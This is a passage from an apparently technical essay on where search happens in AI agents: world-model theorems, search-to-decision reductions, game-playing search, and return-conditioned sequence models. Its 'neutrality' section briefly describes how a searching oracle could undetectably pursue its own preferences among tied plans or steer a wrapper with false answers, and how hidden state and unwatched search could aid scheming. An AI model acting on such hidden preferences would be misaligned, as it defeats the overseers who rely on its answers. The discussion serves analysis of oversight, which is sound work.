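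Someone must also be able to score the sample. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) objects that the usual set-up requires a set of scored states before the agent starts, which isn't available when the agent can discover rewards only by trial and error. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) let the agent choose its own trials and report that it can identify an unseen reward in a handful of episodes.

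### Recovering a predictor from an agent

TD3 did best in Meta Motivo's tests without any explicit model of how the body moves, but it learns for one reward at a time, so its result doesn't show that an agent with many goals can do without a predictor. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at enough different goals must have learned the environment's transition probabilities, whether or not its designers gave it a model.

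Their goals consist of stages, such as reaching one state and then getting a particular result on the next step, and a goal may also offer alternatives. Suppose that for every goal with up to n stages, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then its choices determine every transition probability P to within

```
| estimated P − true P |  ≤  √( 2·P·(1 − P) / ((n − 1)·(1 − δ)) )
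```

The proof recovers P from the agent's choices. Suppose that each time the agent presses a button, a pump starts with some unknown probability. An examiner gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can pull lever A and then have the pump start at most k times in 50 presses, or pull lever B and then have the pump start more than k times. A competent agent pulls the lever for whichever result is more likely. If it pulls B when k is small and switches to A at about k = 15, the pump starts on about 30 per cent of presses. The examiner only needs to know which lever the agent would pull for each k, so nobody has to press the button.

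Fifty presses make a goal of 101 stages, counting the lever. With δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.07. That is accurate enough to tell a bad pump from a good one, but not to plan far ahead. If pressing the button can lead to only two states, an error of 0.07 allows a ten-step planner to lose about 6 points out of 10 under the simple simulation lemma. Getting the error down to 0.001 would take goals with about 470,000 stages.

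Rare events are even harder to estimate. If the pump explodes once in 1,000 presses, the same 101-stage goals leave an error of up to 0.005, five times the true probability, so an agent can meet the theorem's standard without having learned how often the pump explodes.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover them. The recovered model's average error still fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of stages the agents could manage.

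The theorem applies to deterministic agents that fully observe a finite environment, so it doesn't strictly cover Meta Motivo, whose simulated body has a continuous range of positions. The transition probabilities must stay fixed, and every state must be reachable from every other. The theorem also requires goals with more than one stage. Richens and colleagues prove that even the optimal choices of an agent concerned only with the result of its next action put no useful limit on the transition probabilities.

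Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to partially observed environments. For agents that choose at random, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two levers succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices contain no information about the pump. Cifuentes also shows that an examiner can recover the model from an agent competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumes.

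The recovered probabilities describe the environment, but the agent doesn't have to plan with them. A huge table listing a good action for every goal and history would contain a world model in the theorem's sense, even though looking up an action involves no prediction or comparison of plans.

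## Where the search for good actions is done

Any system that reliably acts well must pick a few good actions out of a great many bad ones. Even if an agent only looks up its actions in a huge table, somebody had to compare plans to fill in the table. The wrapper can do this search while the system runs, the predictor can do it while working out an answer, or the training process can do it beforehand. How complicated the wrapper has to be depends on which of them does the search.

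### Selection measured in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes measuring a process by how small a target it hits. One ranks all the possible outcomes by preference, takes the share that are at least as good as the one achieved, and counts how many halvings it takes to get down to that share:

```
optimisation power in bits  =  log2( 1 / share of outcomes at least as good )
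```

Picking the single best of 2⁴⁰ plans therefore takes 40 bits of optimisation, and achieving a one-in-a-million result takes 19.9 bits. In the greenhouse, choosing the best of four heater and vent settings takes 2 bits, and finding the single best sequence of 72 choices among three actions takes about 114. A 1 per cent quantilizer applies at least 6.6 bits, with the hired hand's habits as the baseline.

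The number depends on the choice of unoptimised starting point. *How to measure optimisation power*, a later post, raises doubts about whether the definition is rigorous and what exactly a million random tries would be. For example, a plan that is far better than one chosen by coin flips may be ordinary for a competent gardener.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post also complained that the measure ignores how many attempts the process needed. One compared two landscapes of equal size, one with a single hill and one with many. Reaching the highest point is worth the same number of bits in both, but always walking uphill is sure to reach it only in the first. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't trying to describe the space relative to a particular way of searching. But for someone building a wrapper, the number of attempts needed determines whether the wrapper can be built at all, and that number depends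 on which questions the oracle can answer.

### Forty decisions and three questions

Suppose a plan consists of 40 yes-or-no decisions, and the objective assigns each complete plan a value from 0 to 1,023. Suppose also that the values follow no pattern the wrapper could exploit.

| Question the oracle can answer | Questions needed | What does the selecting |
|---|---|---|
| "What value does this complete plan have?" | Up to 1.1 trillion | The wrapper |
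| "Can a plan that begins like this still reach value v?" | 50 | The oracle, with some bookkeeping by the wrapper |
| "What is the best plan?" | 1 | The oracle |

If the oracle only reports outcomes, the wrapper has to ask about the plans one at a time. At a thousand questions a second, asking about all 2⁴⁰ would take almost 35 years. The wrapper can stop early and use the best plan it has found. The best of N randomly chosen plans ranks in roughly the top 1/N of all plans, so each doubling of the number of questions adds about one bit of selection. A million questions give about 20 bits, and getting all 40 would take about a million times as many.

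An oracle that answers questions about partial plans makes this much easier. The wrapper first finds the highest value any plan can reach, by asking whether some plan reaches 512 and then halving the remaining range each time. Ten questions are enough for 1,024 values. It then settles the decisions in order:

```
v = highest value that any plan can reach          (10 questions)
for each decision from 1 to 40:
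    if "yes" here can still lead to v, choose yes
    otherwise, choose no                           (40 questions)
```

On a frosty night in the greenhouse, the best achievable survival rate was 96 per cent. The first question is whether the crop can still reach 96 per cent with the heater off. It can't, so the heater goes on. The next is whether it can reach 96 per cent with the heater on and the vent open. It can't, so the vent stays shut.

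A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so no wrapper can identify one plan out of 2⁴⁰ with fewer than 40 such answers. This wrapper uses close to that minimum and does almost no planning itself. The oracle does the planning when it answers. To answer the question about the first decision, it has to determine whether any of 550 billion complete plans reaches v.

The trillion-question figure is a worst case, and real problems usually have some structure. If every decision added a fixed amount to the value regardless of the others, 41 questions to the outcome oracle would be enough, one for a starting plan and one for each decision changed on its own. A greenhouse with 20 possible states, four settings and 12 hourly steps has 16.8 million sequences of settings. But if a setting's effect depends only on the hour and the current state, the wrapper can work backwards from morning using 960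 questions about single steps.

The distinction also explains why the chess classifier needed only a simple wrapper. Its network evaluates a partial plan by estimating how good a position can still become after a given move, so about 30 queries per turn are enough.

### Search-to-decision reduction

Complexity theorists call the 50-question procedure a *search-to-decision reduction*. A decision problem is to determine whether a solution exists, and the corresponding search problem is to find one. *Notes on Complexity Theory* (Katz, 2011) demonstrates the reduction on satisfiability, the problem of whether any setting of a formula's 0-or-1 variables makes the formula true. A program sets the first variable to 0 and asks a satisfiability oracle whether the remaining variables can still be set to make the formula true. If they can't, it changes the first variable to 1. It then repeats the process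 for each remaining variable.

The University of Toronto course notes *Search and Optimization Problems* (2015) add the step of finding the best value first. Their example is the largest clique in a network, which is the largest group whose members are all connected to each other. The program checks whether there is a clique of size 1, then size 2, and so on. Once it has found the largest size, it deletes members of the network one at a time, keeping each deletion if a clique of that size remains. Checking values one by one, as the notes do, would take over a thousand questions for 1,024 values, so the total of 50 depends on halving the range with each question.

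Katz shows that the reduction works for every NP-complete problem. These are the hardest of the problems whose solutions are quick to check. A fast way to tell whether such a problem has a solution also gives a fast way to find one. So an oracle that lets a trivial wrapper find excellent plans can't be much simpler than a planner.

The reduction probably doesn't work for every problem. Katz's conjectured exception is factoring. A computer can quickly decide whether a large number is composite, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A yes-or-no oracle for compositeness wouldn't help, but one that determines whether the number has a factor below m would do the hard part, since a program could use its answers to find a factor by repeatedly halving the range.

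### What happens to neutrality

So a thin wrapper is enough only if the oracle already searches, and in that case its neutrality needs a separate argument.

The question "What is the best plan?" can have many right answers, whereas a question about one plan's outcome has only one, regardless of who benefits from it. With 2⁴⁰ plans and 1,024 possible values of the objective, each value belongs to about a billion plans on average. If a billion plans tie for best, the oracle has to pick one of them, and the question leaves up to 30 bits of that choice undetermined. The oracle might simply return the first plan it finds. But an oracle with a preference of its own could use it to choose among the billion without scoring any lower on the stated objective, and no test of whether its plans are optimal would detect this.

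Questions about partial plans give the oracle less choice, because each has one right answer and the wrapper breaks ties by its own rule. The difficulty is catching wrong answers. A false "yes" is exposed when the finished plan falls short of v. But a false "no" steers the wrapper away from good plans, and exposing it requires finding a plan that the oracle's answer ruled out. Training a system to search well may also produce a component that searches for something nobody intended.

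A formal distinction in *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) may help here. A *stationary* oracle draws its answer to a given query from the same probability distribution every time. An *agentic* oracle controls its own work towards a goal, has access to an environment such as a file system, or both. It can keep a hidden state between calls, so the distribution of its answers to the same query may change over time.

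Stationarity rules out memory, which would help an oracle scheme, but a stationary oracle can still have preferences. For example, a broker who recommends the same overpriced fund to every client is stationary. A stationary oracle can also search, since Wang allows it to have a complicated interior. The caller sees only the final answer and, as Wang stresses, generally can't even estimate how much work went into it.

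Wang shows that a wrapper can run an agentic oracle's program itself, assuming the full program is available and gets its answers by calling a stationary oracle. The wrapper produces the same behaviour using no more tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Engineers can therefore move the search out of the oracle and into code they can read. Wang calls this assumption strong and often unrealistic for commercial systems, which rely on private tools and models.

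Moving the search out of the oracle can also be expensive when nobody can simply copy the program. Wang compares an oracle that remembers earlier stages with one that needs the whole history again at each stage. For a task with 100 stages and 1,000 new tokens per stage, the oracle with memory reads 100,000 tokens and the one without reads 5,050,000. Even if rereading a remembered token costs a tenth as much as reading a new one, the oracle with memory is about 8.5 times cheaper. This gives developers a reason to keep the search inside the oracle, where they can't watch it.

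An oracle that searches by trying things in the world may also take a bad action that puts the goal out of reach. After a bad answer from a stationary oracle, the user only has to ask another question. In Wang's model, each call makes progress with probability p, ruins the task with probability π, or changes nothing. A task with L stages then succeeds with probability (p/(p + π))^L. With 40 stages, a 60 per cent chance of progress and a 1 per cent chance of ruin per call, the probability of success is 52 per cent, even with unlimited calls.

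### Go and chess with and without search

Board games show how much of the work of choosing actions a network can take over, because engineers can run the same network with or without a search. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017, uses a network that takes a Go position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to simulate lines of play. Each line follows moves that have looked good so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates as probable and the search has rarely tried. At the end of the line, the network evaluates the new position, and the search updates the average evaluation of each move along the line. After the simulations, the program favours the moves that the search tried most often.

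In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report a rating of 5,185 for the complete program with five seconds per move. The network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, rated 3,055. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four, so the network would almost never beat the complete program, which is 2,130 points ahead.

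Yet 3,055 is a strong rating. The network reached it without looking any moves ahead, and AlphaGo Fan, the searching program that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated only 89 points higher, at 3,144.

The quick judgement of AlphaGo Zero's network compresses the results of searches done during training. The program plays against itself using tree search, and the network learns to predict the moves the search chooses and the winner of each game. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. In a first, shorter run, the program played 4.9 million games this way, with 1,600 simulations for each move.

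The same is true of grandmaster-level chess "without search". Ruoss and colleagues estimate that labelling their training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's time, or about 24 years. They also ran a tournament that included two older programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with the search on and off:

| Program | Move-choosing network alone | Position-valuing network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
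|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

They warn that the programs differ in training and in how much of the game's history they see, so small differences in their scores mean little. Comparing the same program with and without search is cleaner, and search adds between 440 and 693 points.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Hex, a simple game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He found that computing power used in training and computing power used during play can replace each other according to a simple relationship. This surprised him because he had thought of computing during play as much less demanding. His explanation is that a search during play has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every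 position it might encounter.

Jones also suggests that Hex players may in effect draw on pools of strategies proportional to their computing power, with the win going to whoever has the best single strategy. A player with twice the computing power would then win two games in three, a lead of about 120 rating points. This fits the measure in bits fairly well, since doubling the pool adds one bit. It also fits his finding that ratings rise with the logarithm of training compute at a rate that doesn't depend on board size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) restates this finding. But Jones cautions that some of the smoothness of this rise may be peculiar to Hex. In the self-play chess project described earlier, the last tenfold increase in searches added only about a third of the 400 points that his suggestion would imply.

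In 2008, Yudkowsky noted that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue optimised once, while the program had to optimise afresh in every game. With a network trained on search results, even that second kind of optimisation happens before the game. Someone who inspects the network while it plays will find no tree of moves, but it has still benefited from an enormous amount of selection.

### Sampling a base model many times

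The same question arises for language models. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Developers can train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check. It then solves many more problems on the first attempt. This training might give the model a new ability, or it might make the model more reliable at producing right answers it could already produce.

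Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by drawing many answers to each problem and counting it as solved if at least one was right. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one answer per problem, but the base models overtook them when many answers were drawn. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to give solutions the base model could already produce.

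Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, and training raises this to once in two. Training has made success 50 times as likely, which amounts to 5.6 bits of selection. Without that training, a wrapper could draw 256 answers from the base model and have a 92 per cent chance that at least one is correct.

The wrapper would still need a way to identify the correct answer, which the experiment did with an answer key. In some fields, a proof checker or software tests can replace the key, but a person asking for advice about a lease has no such check. The comparison therefore shows what a base model could contribute to a wrapper with a perfect checker. Some of the correct answers may also be lucky guesses, particularly when the answer is a small whole number. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so much larger reinforcement learning runs may since have taught models solutions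 that a base model would almost never produce.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) use no checker and leave the base model unchanged. They change how they draw answers from it, so that complete answers to which it assigns high probability come up much more often. For example, if one complete answer is twice as likely as another, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 16 times as likely. Doing this exactly would require listing every possible answer, which is impossible in practice, so the program writes one answer, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onwards, and uses the model's probabilities to decide whether to keep each new version. Karan and Du report results on mathematics, coding and science questions that come close to those of reinforcement training and sometimes exceed them.

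The wrapper does the searching and generates far more text than a single answer would need, but it selects solely by the likelihood the predictor assigns. This works when the likely answer is the correct one, but it wouldn't help a grower who wants to kill the crop, because the procedure doesn't refer to any objective.

### The intelligence forklift

In *GPT as an intelligence forklift*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) compares large predictors to a forklift, which does the lifting for whoever drives it. He is much weaker than a champion strongwoman, but he and a forklift together are stronger than she is. He thinks intelligence belongs to the whole system, as strength does in this example. The predictor's driver can be a person or an AI agent made from the predictor by fine-tuning or prompting.

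His main argument is that if intelligence grows with the computation that goes into a model, most of that intelligence has to come from predicting stored data, because a model can't take trillions of training steps if it must act and wait for a reward each time. In a comment under the post, he says 99.9 per cent of the computation behind GPT-3.5 went into the predictor, and describes the rest as a light adapter that turns it into a useful chatbot.

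The other view emphasizes the loop, since a predictor pursues no goal without one. In a reply to Barak, one reader agreed that training on prediction mostly gives a model intelligence without agency, but said that anyone can very easily turn the model into an agent, as AutoGPT had just done by running GPT-4 in a loop. The reader added that competition pushes people to do so.

The two views overlap, since Barak accepts that people can build agents from predictors and that such agents will be useful, but they have different implications. If the predictor does nearly all the work of finding good actions, then a better predictor should improve every agent built on it by about the same amount, and a cleverer wrapper should matter little. Barak infers that many agents with competing objectives are more likely than one dominant agent, because they can all use the same predictor. He adds that this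 might not be safer. If the loop supplies the agency, then goal-directed behaviour should mostly disappear when someone removes the loop, however large the model. Rules about memory, tools and unattended running would then limit more of the danger than rules about the size of predictors.

The figure of 99.9 per cent doesn't settle the question. It describes a model from 2023, and developers have since put much more of their computing into reinforcement learning. More importantly, a small share of the computation can add a lot of ability. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero gained 2,130 Elo points from five seconds of search per move. Jones attributes this to the search only having to choose a move for one position.

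The chess tournament comes closer to a fair test because the network and the search can be changed separately. Replacing AlphaZero's position-valuing network with Leela's adds 426 points when neither program searches. Keeping AlphaZero's network and adding 400 simulations per move adds 478. In this one case, the search wrapper improved play about as much as a considerably better network did. If that carries over to language models, a company with an unusually good private wrapper could stay well ahead of rivals who rent the same predictor, and Barak's scenario of many evenly matched agents would be less likely. It may not carry over, because chess has exact rules for simulating each move and a clear definition of winning, and most tasks people give to language models have neither.

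## Sequence models conditioned on a desired return

A network that predicts Stockfish's next move plays well because Stockfish does. Most records come from less reliable players, and a model that predicts their usual action will do about as well as they did. *Return-conditioning* is a way to get better actions from records of mixed quality. An engineer labels each step in the records with the total reward still to come (the *return-to-go*), then trains a model to predict the action from the situation and this total. When the system runs, its wrapper gives the model a high return-to-go and carries out the action it predicts.

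The rule that such a model follows, given unlimited records, comes from Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*

```
P(a | s, R)  =  P(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)
```

Here P(a | s) is how often action a appears in the records for situation s, and P(R | s, a) is how often return R followed that action. The denominator is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect how they compare.

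Suppose a careless assistant heats the greenhouse on only 20 per cent of frosty nights. The crop survives on 96 per cent of the nights when he heats and on 40 per cent of the nights when he doesn't. The return is 1 if the crop survives and 0 if it dies. If the wrapper requests a return of 1, heating gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.192, and leaving the heater off gets 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32. The model therefore heats with probability 0.192 / 0.512, or 37.5 per cent.

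The explicit loop would compare the crop's chance of survival with the heater on (0.96) and off (0.40), and heat every frosty night. Return-conditioning instead estimates what the assistant did on nights that turned out well, without comparing the actions' expected values. He usually left the heater off, so it was off on most of those nights too. Sampling actions from this estimate raises the crop's survival rate only from 51 per cent, the assistant's own average, to 61 per cent. If the wrapper always took the model's most probable action, it would never heat, and survival would fall to 40 per cent.

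The influence of past habits is also useful because it prevents the rule from multiplying any action's probability by more than 1/P(R | s), which is about 2 here. A quantilizer has the same kind of limit, with the hired hand's habits in place of the assistant's. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) suggests that return-conditioning also needs no extra safeguards against the optimiser's curse, because it doesn't maximise a learned estimate of value.

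### One step of the Decision Transformer

The Decision Transformer uses the type of neural network behind most language models. It treats a record as a long series of items in a repeating order (return-to-go, state, action) and learns to predict each action from the items before it. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, one step goes like this:

1. The wrapper sets the target to 90, roughly the best return in the data.
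2. The network receives up to 30 recent steps, ending with the target and the current screen, and predicts an action.
3. The wrapper carries out the action, and the game returns a new screen and a reward of, say, 1.
4. The wrapper subtracts the reward, so the next target is 89, and goes back to the second step.

After the wrapper sets the first target, its only calculation is a subtraction. It doesn't list candidate actions or score outcomes. The network only needs to predict actions. Chen and colleagues say that training it to predict states and returns as well didn't improve its performance.

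The main forerunner is *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019). Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts rewards, while Schmidhuber's system takes them as commands, such as "get so much reward within so much time", and outputs actions. It learns by treating whatever it achieved between any two moments as if it had been commanded to achieve it. A run of 1,000 steps therefore gives about half a million training examples, one for each pair of moments.

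In 2021, Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading method that learns from fixed records and deliberately keeps its value estimates low. Across four Atari games, the Decision Transformer scored higher on two, slightly lower on one, and far lower on Qbert, with 15 to CQL's 104 on a scale where a professional player scores 100. On simulated walking robots, it averaged 74.7 to CQL's 63.9. A later table lists CQL at 77.6 on these robots, so the Decision Transformer's lead there depends on which CQL figure one uses.

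In one game, the player must pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door in the third. Random play succeeds 3 per cent of the time. After training on 10,000 random games, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time and CQL 13.3 per cent, but a model that imitated only the successful games did just as well as the Decision Transformer, at 95.1 per cent. Imitating the best tenth of the records also matched the Decision Transformer on robot tasks with plenty of data. On Atari, with little data, this kind of imitation did far worse, scoring 2.5 at Pong against the Decision Transformer's 106, so the poorer records must have contained useful information.

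The later table comes from *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021), which introduces the Trajectory Transformer. This model predicts states and rewards as well as actions, and a search program uses these predictions to plan. The program extends several partial plans at once, keeps those with the highest sum of predicted reward so far and predicted return-to-go, and carries out the first action of the best one. This is the explicit loop, except that the model also proposes the candidate actions, which keeps them similar to those in the records.

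The Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9 on the walking robots. The difference was much larger in a set of mazes where a four-legged robot earns a reward only at the goal. There, the Trajectory Transformer averaged 84.0 when a value estimate from another method guided its search. That method alone averaged 63.2, and the Decision Transformer averaged 11.8. However, the search could take several seconds to choose one action.

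### The luck problem

Suppose there are two options. "Safe" always pays 5. "Gamble" pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 on average. Each option appears in half of the records.

| Request | Matching records | What the model does | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | Winning gambles | Always gambles | 1 |
| At least 5 | Safe choices and winning gambles | Plays safe 91% of the time | 4.6 |
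| Exactly 5 | Safe choices | Always plays safe | 5 |
| Exactly 0 | Losing gambles | Always gambles | 1 |

A request for 10 makes the model gamble, which gives the worst average result available. This happens because the request selects records by their result, and only lucky gambles have that result. More records wouldn't help, because they would contain the same proportions. Treating the model's choice as an intervention wouldn't help either, because nothing hidden influenced the choices in the records and the gamble wins one time in ten whoever takes it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that in a random environment, requesting a high return favours actions with a good upper tail over actions with a good average.

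A user who knew that the best achievable average return was 5 could request 5. But in the assistant's greenhouse the only returns are 0 and 1, so no request gets the heater turned on every frosty night. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a similar case. Using illustrative numbers, suppose a good action yields a return of 1 nine times out of ten and a bad action does so once in ten, but the bad action appears in 90 per cent of the records. Requesting 1 then gives each action a probability of one half.

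Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that gambling always wins in the records matching a request for 10. They prove that, even with unlimited data, the model can reliably achieve a requested result only if the environment responds to actions the same way in the matching records as it does in general. This condition holds in the example for a request of 5 but not for a request of 10.

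Their repair, ESPER, changes the labels in three stages:

1. A network sorts the records into groups. Training penalises it if knowing a record's group helps a second network predict what the environment did next, so the groups should reflect the player's choices and not luck.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The action model trains on these averages in place of the actual returns.

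In the example, the gambles form one group with an average return of 1, and the safe choices form another with an average return of 5. The highest label in the data is now 5, and requesting it selects the safe option.

Paster and colleagues tested the repair, ESPER, on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the player wins by making a tile worth 128. Ordinary return-conditioning won 57 per cent of games, CQL 70 per cent and ESPER 81 per cent. Using all 5 million steps of data instead of a twentieth did not improve ordinary return-conditioning. ESPER also did best at Connect Four against a partly random opponent, scoring 0.99 out of 1. For ordinary return-conditioning in this game, the paper gives a best score of 0.8 in a table but no more than 0.2 in the text.

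ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment responds, and its results can vary with how the records happen to fall into groups. It also brings back the averaging over outcomes that return-conditioning had left out, but does it when preparing the labels, whereas the explicit loop does it while the system runs. Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected rewards as commands in random environments. He noted that when chance also affects the next state, one can estimate these expected rewards by *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from later situations to earlier ones and is the basis of much traditional reinforcement learning.

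### When return-conditioning finds good policies

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return-conditioning comes close to the requested return under three conditions:

- the requested return occurs in at least a fraction α of the records that start from the same situation;
- the environment is nearly deterministic, so that each step departs from its normal result with probability at most ε;
- the target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

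With H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the average result falls short of the request by at most

```
shortfall  ≤  ε · (1/α + 2) · H²
```

If nothing is random after the start and the wrapper requests the best achievable return, the model follows the best policy. If one step in 1,000 goes differently and the requested return occurs in 5 per cent of the records, the limit on the model's shortfall is 2.2 points out of 10 for a ten-step task. For the greenhouse's 72 steps, the limit is 114 points out of 72, which guarantees nothing. The limit also gets weaker as the requested return gets rarer, so it is weakest when the wrapper requests a much higher return than the people in the records achieved.

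Even without randomness, the records may have to be enormous. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a player picks one of two machines and then presses buttons up to 20 times. The first wrong press ends the game. Each right press earns 1 point on machine A and half a point on machine B, so perfect play earns 20 points on A and 10 on B. The people in the records press the right button one time in ten on A and half the time on B.

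To get 5 points, a player needs five right presses in a row on A, which happens once in 100,000 games, or ten in a row on B, which happens about once in 1,000. A request for 5 points therefore selects B almost every time. Only a request for more than 10 points reliably selects A, but the recorded players score that high less than once in ten billion games. Dynamic programming can estimate each button's effect from a few presses and then calculate the best strategy.

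Return-conditioning also generally can't combine good parts of different records. Engineers call combining them *stitching*, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the inability to do it as the method's central limitation. Suppose one grower sows seeds either indoors or outdoors. Only the indoor ones come up, but she never waters them, so her return is always 0. A second grower buys young plants, waters them and gets a return of 1. Dynamic programming would assign a return of 1 to sowing indoors and then watering. But no record begins with sowing and ends with a return of 1, so asking a return-conditioned model for 1 doesn't make it favor sowing indoors over outdoors.

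The four-legged robot's mazes require stitching, and the Decision Transformer scored 0 on all the medium and large ones. However, it can sometimes stitch. In a small route-finding puzzle, Chen and colleagues added a rule favouring short paths and found that 15.8 per cent of the paths their model produced combined pieces of different records.

Return-conditioning can still be the better choice in practice. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested six methods on a simulated hand that manipulates a pen, using 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations. The Decision Transformer did best, while one of the dynamic programming methods was highly unstable. They recommend return-conditioning for tasks that meet its conditions because it is simple and easy to debug.

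### From returns to advantages

By June 2025, more than 2,000 publications had cited the Decision Transformer, according to *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025). Researchers have since dropped parts of the original design. The survey for economists reports that a small ordinary network, given only the current state and a target, matches the Decision Transformer on most of the walking tasks. The target therefore seems to matter more than the transformer. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) finds that including earlier targets in the input is unnecessary and worsens performance.

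Robotics researchers use a version that replaces the return with an *advantage*, which is how much better an action is expected to be than the usual behaviour in the same situation. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), a separate network estimates values, and each action gets a yes-or-no label depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold. The robot's policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with this label as an extra input. *DistAL* (2026) follows a similar design. It adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the robot's instructions and sets the threshold so that 30 per cent of the labels are positive. When the robot runs, the label is always positive.

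This version can solve the luck problem. In the gambling example, the usual behaviour earns 3 on average, so the safe option has an advantage of 2 and the gamble has an advantage of −2. Conditioning on a positive label therefore selects the safe option. The estimates have to be true averages, though. If the engineer computed the gamble's advantage from a single win, it would be 7, and the gamble would also get a positive label.

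The rule for choosing actions has the same form as before. *ROVE* (2026) writes it as the usual behaviour reweighted by the probability that an action is an improvement, so the usual behaviour still influences the result. To reduce that influence, *ROVE* predicts the robot's movement under both labels and amplifies the difference between the two predictions.

Training doesn't guarantee that the label has much effect. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) reports that simple advantage-conditioned policies often ignore it, and that requests for a high advantage often produce actions with a lower advantage than requested. Replacing the true advantages with random ones hardly changed the direction of the training updates. A model can predict most recorded actions quite well from the situation alone, so learning what the label means may improve its predictions only slightly.

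### Other objectives and higher requests

A user can ask a return-conditioned model for any level of the reward it trained on, including the lowest. The grower with whitefly can request a return of 0 from the assistant's model, which then leaves the heater off on 98 per cent of frosty nights. In Connect Four, ESPER could win or lose almost on demand, depending on the target return. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal as a family of policies, one for each target return.

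Giving the sequence model a different objective requires new labels and retraining. For the grower who wants to save gas, an engineer would replace each night's survival figure in the same log with the negative of the fuel used. This *relabelling* requires no new data from the greenhouse, but the log must include fuel use. The explicit loop needs neither new labels nor retraining if its predictor already forecasts fuel use.

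An engineer can prepare for several objectives by giving each record several labels. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the formula to a list of returns, so a wrapper could request both a live crop and an energy use of 10 kWh. But the user has to know which combinations are possible. A grower who values the crop at 100 and pays 1 per kilowatt-hour would have to work out the best combination herself, while the explicit loop finds it from the prices.

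The label can also be a state to reach. *RvS* (2021) covers models that train on goal states as well as on average rewards, and Janner and colleagues put the desired final state at the beginning of the sequence. Any state reached in a record can then serve as a goal, without any reward. Schmidhuber goes further and allows any command that a program can check against the records, such as reaching a certain state three to five times. He adds that in practice one can train on only finitely many commands, and has to choose them wisely.

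The Trajectory Transformer could avoid relabelling because it predicts states. If a new objective depends only on states, the search program could score the predicted ones directly. The model's estimates of return-to-go would still refer to the old reward, so the model would have to relearn them, or the search would have to look far enough ahead to do without them.

All these methods have difficulty when asked for a higher return than any in the data. The formula then divides zero by zero, because no action ever led to that return. A neural network still outputs an action, which depends on how it generalises from lower returns. Chen and colleagues found that this sometimes works, as in the Atari game Seaquest, where their model could score higher than the best game in its data. They set the target at about five times the best recorded return for both Seaquest and Qbert, but on Qbert the model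 did far worse than CQL. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) says that users generally set the first target above the highest return theoretically possible, to push the model towards good actions, but that a target far too high or too low makes it perform worse.

Schmidhuber's system can test requests for more reward than it has yet received because it keeps collecting experience. It may request twice the highest reward so far, act on that request, and record the result with the reward it actually received. If the attempt does better than any before it, the system can learn from it in the next round of training. A model trained once on a fixed log can't correct itself this way because it doesn't learn from new attempts.

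## Language models prompted to pursue a stated goal

Unlike a return-conditioned model, which receives its objective as a number, a language model can receive it as a sentence, such as "keep the seedlings alive until morning". Nobody has to relabel any records first. This works because predicting text well requires predicting the people who write it.

### How a prompt selects an author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from a simple account of where text comes from. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to tell somebody something, and writes it down. The model sees only the resulting text, but the beginning of a document is evidence about its writer, and the writer's views help to predict the rest:

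```
P(next words | text so far)  =  Σ_w  P(w | text so far) · P(next words | w, text so far)
```

Here w is a type of writer, meaning a set of beliefs and goals. A network that predicts well will give answers close to this sum, even if it doesn't calculate the sum term by term.

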